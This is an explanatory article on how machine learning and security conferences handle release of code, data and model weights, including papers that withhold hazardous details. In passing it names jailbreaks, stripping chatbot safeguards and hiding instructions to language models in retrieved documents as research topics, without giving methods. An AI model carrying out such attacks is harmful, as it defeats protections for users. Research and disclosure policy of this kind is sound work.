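# Code, data and model release expectations at machine learning venues, and papers that withhold hazardous details

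## How machine learning conferences choose papers and came to ask for code

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. Its researchers publish mostly at conferences. The large conferences ask authors to release a paper's code, data or trained model to the public so that other people can check the results and build on them. Some authors withhold material because an employer owns it or because it contains private records. Others withhold it because it includes hazardous details, meaning information that could help someone cause serious harm, such as a reliable way to strip the safeguards from a chatbot. Conferences wrote their rules with ownership and privacy in mind, and researchers now disagree about how those rules should treat authors who withhold material for fear of misuse.

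### Why conferences matter more than journals

In machine learning, the conference paper is the publication that counts, whereas in most sciences it is the journal article that follows a conference talk. Reviewers referee the conference paper in full, and it goes into a permanent record that other researchers cite. The best-known venues are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations).

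Speed is part of the reason. According to NeurIPS's published dates, authors who submitted a paper by 6 May 2026 could expect a decision on 24 September, and the conference opens on 6 December. Machine learning journals accept papers all year round, but NeurIPS (2026) gave 88 papers from three journals a place at this year's conference so that they would "get increased visibility", a kind of help that few medical journals would need.

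*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,206 papers at five leading conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. NeurIPS alone received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290 (24.52%), according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Authors whose paper is rejected usually wait for the next conference's deadline and submit again. Because most submissions are rejected, authors have good reason to follow even a mild request from the organisers.

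### One paper's route to publication

The NeurIPS (2026) main track handbook sets the rules for papers submitted in May 2026. Authors upload one file with up to nine pages of content, followed by references, any appendices and the paper checklist, a form on which they state what they report and release and explain any omissions. They may add a second file of up to 100 megabytes with code and data. Neither file may reveal who they are. The organisers desk-reject papers that break the anonymity rules, which means they turn them down without judging their merit.

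NeurIPS then gave reviewers from 29 May to 25 June to read it. They grade its quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4 and give it an overall score from 1 to 6. An overall score of 6 requires exceptionally strong reproducibility, and the scale gives "inadequate reproducibility" as one example of a reason for a 2, which is a rejection. Reviewers can choose whether to open the code but must keep it confidential, so code submitted at this stage is visible to only a handful of people and is not yet released.

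A reviewer who suspects that a paper could cause harm can flag it for an additional review by ethics reviewers, whom the conference selects. NeurIPS (2025) had 641 ethics reviewers last year, alongside 21,921 ordinary reviewers. Ethics reviewers comment on the paper but cannot reject it. In extreme cases, the programme chairs, who run the selection process, can reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality.

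The area chair, a senior researcher who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision, has the most influence on the outcome. The organisers write in NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) that the area chairs' judgement "largely determines our program". This year, as a trial, area chairs also wrote a first summary before the authors replied, listing the concerns that the authors had to answer. The authors saw the reviews on 22 July and had until 27 July to respond. They could not submit a revised paper or include links, except that they could send the area chair an anonymous link to their code if a reviewer had asked for it. A week of discussion with the authors followed, then a week without them. If a reviewer complains that a paper leaves something out, the area chair decides how much weight to give the complaint.

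After a paper is accepted, its authors prepare the final text, called the camera-ready version, which takes the reviewers' comments into account and may run one page longer. This is a natural time to release code, because the authors can now put their names on it and link to it publicly. NeurIPS later posts the reviews of accepted papers, and those of rejected papers if the authors agree. At ICLR, anyone can read the submissions, reviews and replies on the OpenReview site during the review process.

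### What another researcher can do with code, data and weights

Researchers use the word "artifacts" for the things a paper relies on besides its text. A typical paper's artifacts come from two stages, training and inference. In training, a program adjusts the model's weights, a large set of numbers, until the model does well on a body of data. In inference, someone runs the finished model on new inputs.

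Researchers who have the training code and the data can repeat the training and check whether they get the reported numbers. The code is useful even without the data because it includes details that didn't fit in the paper. It can also reveal mistakes that aren't apparent from the paper, such as test questions being included in the training data. With the data alone, other people can try a rival method on the same examples or check the examples for faults.

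Anyone who has a model's weights can run it at once, test it on inputs that its developers never tried, and train it further, all without paying for the original training. In *Position* (2026), Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet point out that one can hardly tell from the weights alone which data and training scheme the developers used. They also describe weights plus inference code, without training code, as the compromise that people usually accept from companies. That compromise suits a company that wants to protect its methods, but it is a poor fit for a model that can do something dangerous, because anyone with the weights can use that ability.

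A result can be reproduced by rerunning the original code or by writing new code from the paper's description. Rerunning the code shows whether it yields the numbers in the paper, but repeats any bugs. Reimplementing the method tests whether the result survives a change of code and whether the description was complete, though a failure doesn't show which of the two was at fault. Researchers use different terms for these checks. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020), a report on the NeurIPS 2019 programme, uses "reproducible" only for work repeated with the same data and tools, and "robust" for results obtained with new code. Coakley and colleagues do not make this distinction. An author who withholds code prevents a rerun but leaves reimplementation possible, whereas one who redacts the method from the text may prevent both.

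### Doubts before 2019

By the late 2010s it was clear that many computer experiments were hard to repeat, even though they should be easy to repeat because people build the whole apparatus and can copy it exactly. Pineau and colleagues cite several studies in which new methods did no better than old ones tuned with equal care, and others in which results changed with the random numbers used to start training. John Langford, in *Code submission should be encouraged but not compulsory* (2019), recalls that irreproducible results had already helped to make neural networks unpopular when he was a graduate student. He also mentions a "latent suspicion" that authors cheat.

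Joelle Pineau, a researcher at McGill University and Facebook, raised the problem in a talk at NeurIPS in December 2018. For the talk, her group surveyed 50 papers from that year's NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in her field, reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. *Machine Learning Reproducibility* (Pineau and Sinha, 2019), a set of slides, repeats the results. The survey showed that missing code was only part of the problem. While 90% of the papers gave all the settings of the method they proposed, only 60% did so for the methods they compared it with. 55% linked to code, and only 5% tested whether their improvements were statistically significant. Fifty papers from one subfield are a small sample, and reinforcement learning is known for unstable results, so the survey is weak evidence about the rest of machine learning.

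### The NeurIPS 2019 programme

NeurIPS responded with a programme that combined a code submission policy, a checklist and a reproducibility challenge. The programme chairs drafted the policy, and the NeurIPS board approved it before the May 2019 submission deadline.

Its terms were narrower than people often remember. The policy covered only papers that contributed a new algorithm, or a change to an existing one, and reported experiments with it. Purely theoretical papers fell outside it, as did papers that claimed no new algorithm. For the rest, code was "expected but not enforced". NeurIPS wanted it only from accepted papers, and only by the camera-ready deadline of 27 October 2019, so the policy did not make code part of the decision to accept. Authors could supply a clean reimplementation in place of the code they had actually run. The code did not have to work as it stood, either, if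 it depended on things that the authors could not release:

- a dataset, for instance one with private records;
- specialised hardware, such as a robot;
- commercial or closed software libraries, provided that the paper's own algorithm was not inside them.

NeurIPS asked authors who relied on one of these exemptions to explain what they had left out and why.

The checklist was compulsory, although code submission was not. Authors completed it at submission and again for the camera-ready version, answering yes, no or not applicable to each item. Some items covered links to downloadable code and data, but most concerned reporting, including how authors chose their settings, how many times they ran each experiment and whether they defined their error bars. Some answers were odd. In 87% of submissions, authors said they had clearly defined their measures and statistics, yet in 36% they said error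 bars did not apply to their results. Neither the checklist nor the policy mentioned model weights.

Volunteers in the Reproducibility Challenge picked accepted papers and tried to verify their claims. ICLR had hosted the first such event in 2018, partly because its submissions were already public. In 2019, participants from 73 institutions, many of them students on university courses, signed up to test 173 NeurIPS papers. That was roughly one in eight of those accepted, and 84 of the resulting reports went through review. The organisers required code for these reports, although NeurIPS did not require it for the papers being tested.

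Pineau and colleagues list the four objections that they heard most often, with their replies:

- **Confidential data.** Hospitals and banks cannot publish their records. Authors in that position, they suggest, can add results on a public dataset.
- **Proprietary software.** Companies own much of the code. Even so, most industry authors reported having submitted code by the camera-ready deadline, and papers from industry kept a higher acceptance rate than those from universities.
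- **Computing cost.** Almost nobody could afford to repeat the training of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, or of the language model BERT. Other groups nevertheless reproduced both within months.
- **Copied mistakes.** People who rerun faulty code repeat its faults, so a fresh implementation has a value of its own. The reply was that working code makes checking and reimplementing easier.

The list does not include misuse, and neither did the exemptions. An author who thought a dataset dangerous might have used the exemption for data "that cannot be released", since privacy was only an example, but no exemption covered an algorithm that was itself the hazard. This hardly mattered in practice, because an author could decline without penalty. Pineau and colleagues even wrote that full compliance might not be desirable in some cases, but did not say which.

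NeurIPS (2020) extended the policy to new datasets the following year and kept the phrase "expected but not enforced". Under its current guidelines, authors are "strongly encouraged" to submit code if a main contribution rests on an experiment, and NeurIPS still lists special hardware and closed libraries as possible reasons for code that does not run. Elsewhere in the 2026 handbook, the code of ethics calls for safeguards when authors release models with a high risk of misuse.

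### How many papers come with code

People still quote the code-sharing figures from 2018 and 2019. At NeurIPS 2018, which merely allowed authors to attach code, fewer than 50% of papers included it at the camera-ready stage. ICML 2019 "highly" encouraged code, and the share was 36% at submission and 67% at camera-ready. At NeurIPS 2019, it was 40% at submission and 74.4% at camera-ready. The 2019 figures call for caution because the NeurIPS ones rest on what authors ticked on the checklist, and reviewers confirmed the code for only 71.5% of the submissions that claimed to include it. The ICML chairs had also told authors that detailed pseudocode, an outline of a program in near-ordinary language, would count as code.

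The programme may not have caused the rise in code sharing. Coakley and colleagues used a language model to analyse 56,800 papers and found that the share of experimental papers that mention a link to their code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. The rise began well before any checklist, and at NeurIPS it ran at about five percentage points a year both before and after 2019. Comparing slopes could miss a single jump in 2019, but the comparison does not suggest that the checklist sped up the rise.

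A link is not the same as code. Hicsonmez and colleagues followed the links, tried to download each repository and had a language model check what was inside. Their counts give the following shares of all accepted papers:

| Conference | Code, 2021 | Code, 2024 | Code, 2025 | Weights, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 38% | 51% | 49% | 17% |
| ICML | 31% | 44% | 44% | 16% |
| ICLR | 48% | 52% | 51% | 22% |

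Hicsonmez and colleagues report a marked decline in 2025 at every conference they studied, but their numbers for these three look more like a plateau. The numbers also don't show a fall from the 74.4% reported for 2019, because that figure came from authors' own answers rather than from opening the repositories. About half of the papers at the leading machine learning conferences now come with code that anyone can find and download, and about a fifth or fewer come with weights.

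Half the field does not release code, and the argument has shifted from whether to ask for it to what should happen when authors refuse. Some researchers would make release a condition of acceptance because they think a conference should not vouch for results that outsiders cannot check. Others would keep encouraging release but accept an author's stated reasons for refusing, much as NeurIPS has done since 2019. A third view is that authors who withhold hazardous details need protection, so that reviewers do not mark a paper down for omitting information that could help someone cause harm.

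## The case for making release a condition of acceptance

Researchers who would require release argue from the fact that reviewers can see little of how results were produced. In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) present two small tables of accuracy scores for programs that classify text by sentiment. They tell the reader that one table came from a real training run and the other from a language model, then admit that both are invented. The example shows that a plausible table is weak evidence that an experiment took place, though it is not evidence of how often authors cheat.

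Honest mistakes are probably the bigger worry. Keita and Homan cite a survey in which Kapoor and Narayanan found data leakage (test data in the training set) in 294 papers across 17 scientific fields. Readers can rarely spot leakage without the code and data, so a result that nobody outside the team can examine is weak evidence, even if the team was careful.

Supporters of a requirement also argue that voluntary release favors authors who withhold their code. Authors who release it have to clean it up and answer questions about it, and they give rivals a head start and let strangers look for their mistakes. Authors who withhold it avoid all of this, which gives them an advantage if reviewers score the two papers alike. A requirement would remove that advantage. It would also help authors whose employers dislike release, because they could reply that the conference requires it.

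Authors may have a reason to release artifacts even without a requirement. *Research artifacts and citations in computer systems papers* reports that papers with a released artifact collect about 34% more citations than similar papers without one. That figure is a correlation, though, and well-staffed groups may both release more and attract more citations in ways the statistical controls miss. Citations also arrive years later, while an author deciding whether to tidy up code is thinking about the next deadline.

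The case for requiring release is strongest when the artifact is the contribution. A paper on a new training method still gives readers an idea if the code is missing. But a benchmark, which is a set of test tasks and a way of scoring them, is useful only if other people can run their models on it. If they can't, the paper contains only its authors' own scores on a test that readers cannot check.

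Supporters argue that hazardous research should not be exempt. Companies and governments may act on a claim that a model is dangerous, so it needs checking more than most claims do. A company can also call a method hazardous to keep it from competitors, and a reviewer who has not seen the method cannot judge whether that is true. These are good reasons not to take an author's word, but weaker reasons to release the material to everyone, since a few trusted people with access could check both the claim and the reason for withholding just as well.

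### Signed records instead of released code

Keita and Homan think that even released code proves too little. Working code shows that a program can produce results of a certain kind, but not that it produced the numbers in the paper, which might come from a luckier run. They want conferences to demand "experiment nonrepudiation", a term adapted from computer security, where nonrepudiation means that people cannot later deny something they did.

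In Keita and Homan's scheme, an observer program watches the experiment without changing it and computes digests of the code, the settings and the printed output. A digest is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character of the original. The observer stores the digests with the reported scores and with readings of how hard the processors worked. An independent service then signs the whole record with a key that the authors never hold, and anyone can verify the signature. Keita and Homan formally require that the probability of an altered record passing verification not exceed the probability of forging a signature plus that of finding two records with the same digest. With current methods, both are practically zero. They have built a working version, K-Veritas, which has a public registry of records.

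The observer never reads the dataset, so a conference could demand proof that an experiment took place without requiring authors to release hazardous data. That would be an unusual form of the strict view. The scheme has gaps, some of which Keita and Homan concede. Authors can run many experiments out of the observer's sight and record only the one they like, and a doctored operating system can feed the observer false readings. Better engineering would not help if test questions had leaked into the training data, because the signed record would be genuine but the result worthless. Someone has to look at the code and the data to find that kind of fault.

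### The Evaluations and Datasets track at NeurIPS

No large conference has adopted signed records, but some have made release compulsory for certain papers. NeurIPS requires it in its Evaluations and Datasets track, which is for papers whose main contribution is a dataset, a benchmark or another way of testing AI systems. Accepted papers appear in the same proceedings as main-track papers, whose authors can still decline to submit code.

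NeurIPS (2026) requires the paper, its data and its code in final form by a single deadline, 6 May. Authors supply a link to code that reviewers can run, and reviewers must be able to reach the data without asking the lead researcher for permission. Authors who are not ready to make their dataset public can use a private preview link, which the hosting sites Harvard Dataverse and Kaggle provide, but the dataset must be public by the camera-ready deadline. If it is not, NeurIPS may remove the paper from the conference and the proceedings.

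Each new dataset needs a metadata file in Croissant, a machine-readable format. The file covers basics, such as which files the dataset contains, and responsible use, including known biases and limitations, any personal or sensitive information, intended uses and likely social impact. After the deadline, NeurIPS ran automated checks and desk-rejected submissions that clearly lacked a valid file. Reviewers of the remaining papers received an automated report on whether the links worked, the hosting site was acceptable and the authors had filled in the required fields.

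Software can check whether a metadata field is filled in, but not whether its contents are true. If an author wrote that a dataset has no dangerous uses, the automated report would show no error even if the claim were false. NeurIPS leaves checking the contents to reviewers. It asks them to let authors correct small mistakes and to report empty or placeholder entries to the area chair.

The rule on code depends on what the paper offers:

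| Main contribution | Is code required? | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| A tool for others to run, such as an evaluation toolkit or a benchmarking platform | Yes, in most cases | Rejection, unless the authors' justification convinces the reviewer |
| A benchmark | Strongly encouraged | The reviewer judges the authors' justification |
| An analysis, a metric or a method of evaluation | Encouraged | The reviewer judges the justification and whether the paper has enough detail to assess its claims |

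For tools, NeurIPS tells reviewers, "No code = reject unless a convincing justification is provided". This is the strict view with an exception, and reviewers decide what is convincing. The softer rule for benchmarks matters less than it seems to, because most new benchmarks come with new data, and the data rules have no equivalent exception. They do allow two ways of keeping data out of general circulation.

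One is controlled access, which NeurIPS calls credentialed or gated access. The authors must show that it is necessary for the public good, and NeurIPS gives ethically sensitive medical data as an example. They must also use an established procedure that meets three conditions:

1. It is open to a large section of the public.
2. It gives people a rapid response and rapid access to the data.
3. Someone guarantees to maintain it for many years.

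The model for controlled access is PhysioNet, a medical data site open to anyone who completes training in handling human-subject data and agrees to the rules. NeurIPS describes controlled access as an exceptional measure and warns that misuse is grounds for desk rejection. Its example of misuse is an author who shields data behind a data transfer agreement, a contract each user would have to sign. The warning addresses the worry about convenient excuses, since an author cannot simply call the data sensitive and then choose who sees them.

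The other way is a private test set. Developers train language models on text from the internet, so a public test can leak into the training data of later models. NeurIPS therefore lets authors keep some test items private, as long as they describe those items in the paper. The main contribution must still be the part they release.

Neither provision mentions data that could help someone cause serious harm. However, NeurIPS's examples of papers that may need an ethics review include a dataset for testing child-safety safeguards that seems to lack appropriate gated access. A reviewer can thus object that a dataset is too open, but any gate on such a dataset would still have to satisfy all three conditions.

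### Artifact evaluation at USENIX Security

Security researchers have more experience with publishing dangerous findings, because much of their work involves breaking systems that people are using. The USENIX Security Symposium is one of the four leading security conferences. It also accepts work on AI, including jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards), training data poisoning and model theft, as long as the work matters to the security of computer systems more broadly.

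Security conferences have used artifact evaluation for years. A committee separate from the paper's reviewers obtains and tests the artifacts, then awards badges that the authors print on the paper. Evaluation was traditionally voluntary and took place after acceptance, so authors could skip it without penalty. In its *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024), USENIX required authors at the 2025 conference to make their results publicly available or explain why they could not. For 2026, USENIX applied this requirement at submission instead of at acceptance.

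1. The authors add an appendix of up to one page, headed "Open Science", to the paper. In it they list every artifact that a reader needs to evaluate the contribution, say how reviewers can get at each one, and explain any omission. USENIX desk-rejects papers without this appendix.
2. The reviewers can use the artifacts, under anonymous links, while they judge the paper. They also decide whether the reasons for any omission are good enough.
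3. If the reviewers accept the paper, the acceptance is conditional. The authors move the artifacts to a site that offers permanent storage, such as Zenodo. A personal website or a page on GitHub, where most programmers keep their code, does not count.
4. The artifact evaluation committee checks that everything the authors promised is publicly available, that it matches what the reviewers had, and that it covers the paper's main contributions. At least two members look at each submission.
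5. If the artifacts fail this check or arrive late, USENIX withdraws its acceptance of the paper.
6. Authors who pass can apply for two further badges. For "Artifacts Functional", the committee checks that the artifacts run as described. For "Results Reproduced", it tries to obtain the paper's main results with them. The authors write a guide that links each major claim to the steps for reproducing it, and they have about four weeks to fix problems with the committee's help.

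The timetable is tight. In the first of the two rounds for 2026, according to USENIX, authors learned on 4 December 2025 that their paper had been accepted and had until 11 December to submit the artifacts. The committee's decision on the artifacts was due on 13 January, two days before the final papers were due.

USENIX Security's compulsory check, for the availability badge, requires only that artifacts be public and permanent. They do not have to work, be correct or have documentation, so an author could pass with code that does not run. Keita and Homan complain that artifact evaluation is optional and comes too late to affect acceptance. Their complaint no longer applies to the availability check at USENIX Security, but it still applies to the two badges that show whether the code works.

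### The exception for dangerous artifacts

USENIX Security lets authors withhold artifacts for reasons such as licences, confidentiality agreements and ethical concerns. Its examples of ethical cases include interview transcripts and zero-day exploits, which are working attacks on flaws that nobody has fixed yet. The call for papers says authors may also withhold an artifact to prevent malicious use of the method "before defenses are deployed", a reason that applies directly to attacks on AI systems.

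To qualify for the exception, authors must give a detailed justification when they submit, and the reviewers must agree with it. If the reviewers disagree, the authors must provide the artifacts or have the paper rejected. An accepted justification covers only the material it applies to, so a team with one dangerous exploit must still publish the rest of its code and data.

For the sensitive part, USENIX recommends restricted access on a site such as Zenodo, which stores the file permanently and lets the authors decide who may open it. Everything else goes in a public repository. Putting harmless material in the restricted one breaks the rules, and USENIX will rescind the paper's acceptance. Authors who cannot publish an artifact can still earn badges by submitting it to the committee, which runs it and tries to reproduce its results. If the results are reproduced, outsiders have at least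 the word of people unconnected with the authors that they hold. Committee members must treat the artifact as confidential and may not keep copies.

This largely answers the strict view's two complaints about safety as an excuse, because people other than the author judge the reason for withholding and can check the result.

The artifact evaluation committee checks whether artifacts are available and work, but is not asked to judge whether they are safe to release. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) similarly criticises artifact evaluation in general because current guidelines and badges do not assess insecure code or exploitable behaviour. At USENIX Security, the paper's reviewers judge potential harm. They also read a required ethics appendix, in which authors must consider everyone the research or its publication might affect. USENIX reminds authors and reviewers that the most ethical choice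 is sometimes not to publish.

The policy has not kept attacks on AI out of the programme. The 2026 papers that passed the availability check, listed in secartifacts' *Results*, include one on jailbreaking voice assistants with sounds that people cannot hear, one on hiding instructions to language models in documents they retrieve, and one on personalised phishing written by language models. These papers show that researchers who build attacks can comply with the rule, although the badge alone does not show whether they released everything or put part of it under restricted access.

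### Whether mandates change what authors do

Requiring release is only worthwhile if authors then release more than they would have anyway. The best evidence comes from *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost* (Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues, 2026), presented at USENIX Security. Earlier studies had covered small sets of papers because people had to search each one by hand. Vansteenhuyse and colleagues wrote a program, ArtiFinder, that finds links to artifacts in a paper's text, and ran it on close to 9,000 papers published since 2000 at the four leading security conferences.

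One study found that sharing rose steadily over 25 years and varied considerably between subfields. Recent changes in conference policy did not consistently coincide with increases in sharing, but they did coincide with a clear move towards stable hosting services.

ReproDB's *Systems vs. Security* seems to contradict this. ReproDB is a database that gathers the published results of artifact evaluation at security and systems conferences, and its makers call mandates such as the one at USENIX Security the "strongest lever", one that more than doubled participation in a single year. The counts in ReproDB's *USENIX Security* bear them out:

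| USENIX Security | Artifacts evaluated | Functional | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, before the mandate | 142 | 126 | 99 |
| 2025, first year of the mandate | 394 | 204 | 150 |

The two findings are compatible because the studies count different things. ReproDB counts artifacts submitted to a committee, and that number is bound to rise when every accepted paper must submit its artifacts. Vansteenhuyse and colleagues count papers that link to artifacts, whether or not a committee saw them. If many authors were already posting their code, the mandate would send more artifacts to the committee without making many more available to the public. This probably explains much of the difference between the findings. The rise in code links at NeurIPS did not speed up after 2019, which fits the same pattern.

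The mandate may also have encouraged authors who had to prepare their code for the compulsory check to seek the two optional badges. The number of artifacts that the committee found functional rose by 78 in a year, and the number with reproduced results rose by 51. One year's figures cannot rule out other causes, such as a larger programme.

The share of evaluated artifacts with the functional badge fell from 89% to 52%, but this does not mean that the code got worse. In 2024 only volunteers took part, and people volunteer code that works. IEEE S&P, another security conference, only "strongly encouraged" authors to share in 2026, and its results resemble those of USENIX Security before its mandate. secartifacts' *Results* for IEEE S&P lists 56 available artifacts, 46 of them (82%) functional.

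Artifact evaluation committees seem to achieve little when release isn't mandatory. Keita and Homan cite a study of nearly 750 machine learning papers at the four security conferences, which found no statistically significant improvement in artifact availability after the conferences introduced these committees.

The shift to stable hosting may be the most useful result. According to *Research artifacts and citations in computer systems papers*, about 20% of released artifacts were no longer accessible four years after publication, mostly because they had been on personal or university websites. Code that disappears within four years is of little use for checking a result that people still cite. A conference can fix this by listing acceptable hosting sites, without requiring anyone to release material they would rather withhold.

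The evidence partly supports the strict view. Mandates put artifacts in front of people who check them and make shared artifacts last longer. The evidence is much less clear on whether mandates persuade reluctant authors to release artifacts. None of these counts covers how often authors asked for exceptions or how often reviewers refused them, which an author with hazardous material would most want to know.

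### A benchmark of dangerous biological knowledge

An invented case shows how the two sets of rules would apply to such an author. Suppose a team of biologists writes 1,000 questions, with worked answers, to measure how much practical help a language model could give someone trying to produce a dangerous virus. The team considers 150 questions harmless but fears that the other 850, read with their answers, would serve as a troubleshooting manual. It wants to publish the harmless questions, the scoring code and the results for a dozen well-known models, and to withhold the rest.

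This paper fits best in the Evaluations and Datasets track. The team is happy to release the scoring code, but the 1,000 questions are new data and fall under the data rules. The team could share all of them with reviewers through a private preview link, but would have to make them public by the camera-ready deadline.

The team could call the 850 questions a private test set, but NeurIPS would then expect the 150 harmless questions to be the main contribution, and those reveal the least about the danger. A reviewer could fairly say that a benchmark of harmless questions about viruses does not measure what the title describes.

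The remaining option is controlled access. The team can make a good argument that it is necessary for the public good, but the procedure must also be open to a large section of the public. A procedure like PhysioNet's works for medical records because the main risk there is a careless user, and a course on handling such records makes users more careful. Someone who wants to build a weapon would take the course and download the file. Keeping such people out would require checking who is asking and why, which would be slow and would turn most applicants away. If the team set up this screening itself, it would also not be an established procedure. Stricter screening would therefore protect the public better but make the procedure less likely to meet the conditions, and the team would risk a desk rejection.

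A pure biology benchmark has too little to do with computer security for USENIX Security. The paper could instead present a new jailbreak and use the 1,000 questions to measure how much dangerous biology the jailbreak gets out of a model. It would then have two hazardous artifacts, the jailbreak and the 850 questions.

The jailbreak fits the exception well. The team would report it to the companies concerned, withhold the code until those companies had deployed a defence, and say so in the Open Science appendix. The questions fit less well, because no company can issue a fix for a virus and the reason for withholding them would be permanent. But USENIX offers its reasons as examples and accepts ethical concerns in general, so the reviewers could still agree to the questions being withheld. The team would then publish the scoring code, the 150 harmless questions and the results, and put the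 other questions under restricted access. It could also let the committee rerun the experiment in confidence and apply for the badge for reproduced results.

This outcome is far better for the team, and arguably for readers, who would get a measurement of the real danger with some outside confirmation. It comes from USENIX, which has the harsher penalty but wrote its exception with attackers in mind. The two NeurIPS provisions deal with patients' records and leaked test answers.

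The USENIX route has its own drawbacks, since more people would have access to the dangerous questions and hardly any of them would be biologists. Security reviewers can tell whether an exploit is dangerous, but they would have to trust the team about a question on growing viruses or find someone who knows. If they were not persuaded, the team would have to choose between releasing the questions and losing the paper. USENIX does tell authors who are in doubt to contact the chairs beforehand, so the team could ask before submitting.

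## The case for encouraging release and accepting reasons for refusal

The main tracks of the large machine learning conferences ask for code but let authors decline, and they seldom make releasing an artifact a condition of acceptance. John Langford supported this approach in his 2019 post, *Code submission should be encouraged but not compulsory*. Supporters think that encouragement already achieves most of what a mandate would, and that a mandate would exclude good papers whose authors are not free to release everything.

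Pineau and colleagues judged the voluntary policy of 2019 "sufficient at this time". Their main evidence was the rise in the share of NeurIPS papers with code between 2018 and 2019. They also argued that the new requests had not put people off, since submissions had grown by nearly 40%. That argument is weak because *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reports growth of roughly 40% a year throughout that period. Pineau and colleagues also conceded that they had no conclusive evidence that papers had improved.

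Pineau and colleagues were "not necessarily aiming for 100% compliance". They give a script that prepares confidential data for training as an example of code that might be better withheld. They also valued the late deadline, because authors from industry often had no code when they submitted in May but provided it by the end of October. They do not explain the delay, but a company may well need those months to clear code for release, and requiring code at submission would have been too early for such papers.

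Another argument concerns honesty. Beygelzimer and colleagues, the NeurIPS 2021 programme chairs, merged the reproducibility checklist with the social impact statements introduced in 2020. Authors had asked for more guidance and more flexibility, so the chairs worded most questions to be about transparency ("Did you include the code...?"). They told authors that they expected some "no" answers and that these would not be grounds for rejection. They put the checklist in the paper template so that authors would see it while still writing, and promised to instruct reviewers to reward authors who are frank about limitations and possible harm.

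If saying "no" to a question about including code led to rejection, some authors would say "yes" and hope that nobody checked. In 2019 a "no" carried no penalty, and reviewers still could not confirm all the code that authors claimed to have included. A penalty would hardly have made the answers more accurate.

The record since then gives less support to the voluntary approach. Only about half of the papers at the leading conferences come with code that anyone can download, and the share has levelled off. Theory papers, which may have no code to release, explain part of the gap but probably not much of it, since only 9% of NeurIPS submissions in 2019 gave theory as their main subject. The counts do not show how many of the other authors had a good reason for withholding code. For NeurIPS, at least, someone could find out from the checklists, which the conference now publishes with each accepted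 paper, whereas in 2021 it only encouraged authors to include them.

### The NeurIPS checklist

The 2026 checklist has sixteen items, and NeurIPS desk-rejects papers that leave it out. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" to each. NeurIPS tells them on the form to add a one- or two-sentence justification, even for "N/A", but calls the justification optional on a separate guidance page. In both places it accepts a "no" with "a proper justification" and says that a "no" is generally not grounds for rejection. Reviewers see the answers and use them as one factor in their evaluation.

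Item 5 of the NeurIPS form covers open access to data and code. NeurIPS tells authors that "no" is acceptable and that "Papers cannot be rejected simply for not including code", unless the code is central to the contribution, as it would be for a new open-source benchmark. The form doesn't list good reasons for answering "no", but NeurIPS gives "no because the code is proprietary" as an acceptable answer on its guidance page. NeurIPS does not mention safety in either version of the item.

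An author who withholds code for safety can still answer "no", since NeurIPS does not limit the reasons. But the guidance available to reviewers allows companies to withhold code for commercial reasons and does not cover code that could hurt people. The omission is probably a historical accident, since misuse was not among the main objections organisers heard in 2019.

The protection in item 5 is also limited. The word "simply" lets a reviewer count missing code against a paper along with other faults. The sentence about rejection covers code but not data or weights, although an author may answer "no" for data as well.

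Item 5 refers authors to the code guidelines, which do not help someone who is withholding code because it is dangerous. The two example reasons NeurIPS lists there, special hardware and closed libraries, explain why submitted code may fail on someone else's machine, not why an author has submitted none. For data, NeurIPS expects authors to describe any access restrictions in the paper.

Item 4 is stricter, and for hazardous work it matters more. Here NeurIPS asks whether the paper discloses everything that a reader needs to reproduce the main experimental results, whether or not the authors provide code and data. It warns that a "no" "will not be perceived well by the reviewers", a warning that it attaches to only one other item, on whether the abstract and introduction match what the paper delivers. NeurIPS does not require code, but it does require every submission to offer "some reasonable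 avenue for reproducibility". What counts depends on the contribution:

- For a new algorithm, the paper should make clear how to reproduce it.
- For a new architecture, meaning the design of a model's parts and how they connect, the paper should describe it clearly and fully.
- For a new model, other researchers should be able either to use it or to build it again, for example from an open dataset or from instructions for constructing one.

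NeurIPS accepts access to a hosted model, which people query over the internet without holding the weights, as one route. The developers of a closed model may restrict access, for instance to registered users, as long as other researchers have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results". Because verifying is enough, the developers of a dangerous model can let outsiders query it to confirm that it scores what the paper reports, without showing them how to make one. NeurIPS sets no minimum here for how many people the authors must admit or how fast, unlike in its Evaluations and Datasets track.

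Hosting helps much less when the hazard is an algorithm, such as a new way to strip a model's safeguards. NeurIPS expects an explanation of the algorithm that others can follow, and that explanation is the dangerous part. Authors in difficult cases may describe their own way of providing for reproducibility, so a reviewer could accept an alternative to that explanation, but NeurIPS does not say what would be enough.

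Item 11 covers safeguards for the responsible release of models and data with a high risk of misuse. NeurIPS suggests usage guidelines, restrictions on access and safety filters, and asks for a "best faith effort". Authors who withhold a dangerous model cannot accurately answer "N/A", because NeurIPS defines it here as meaning that the paper poses no such risks. (In item 13, on new assets, "N/A" means that the authors release none.) The sensible answer is "yes", with the explanation that withholding the model is the safeguard, though NeurIPS does not give withholding as an example.

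The NeurIPS checklist comes closest to accepting safety as a reason for less than full release in item 10, on broader impacts. The item lists "gated release of models" and publishing defences alongside attacks as possible ways to reduce harm. An author could cite gated release when answering item 5, but this would support only controlled access.

### The Code of Ethics

In item 9, authors state whether their research conforms to the NeurIPS Code of Ethics. The code is part of the 2026 handbook, in which NeurIPS gives three pieces of advice on release under the heading of impact mitigation:

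- Authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards that keep their use under control, for example by having users agree to a code of conduct.
- Authors who release artifacts should make accessible what others need to understand them, such as code, weights and settings, so that outsiders can scrutinise and audit them.
- Authors of any submission should provide enough information for others to reproduce the results. This can include code, data and weights, but also a description of the code or of the computing resources.

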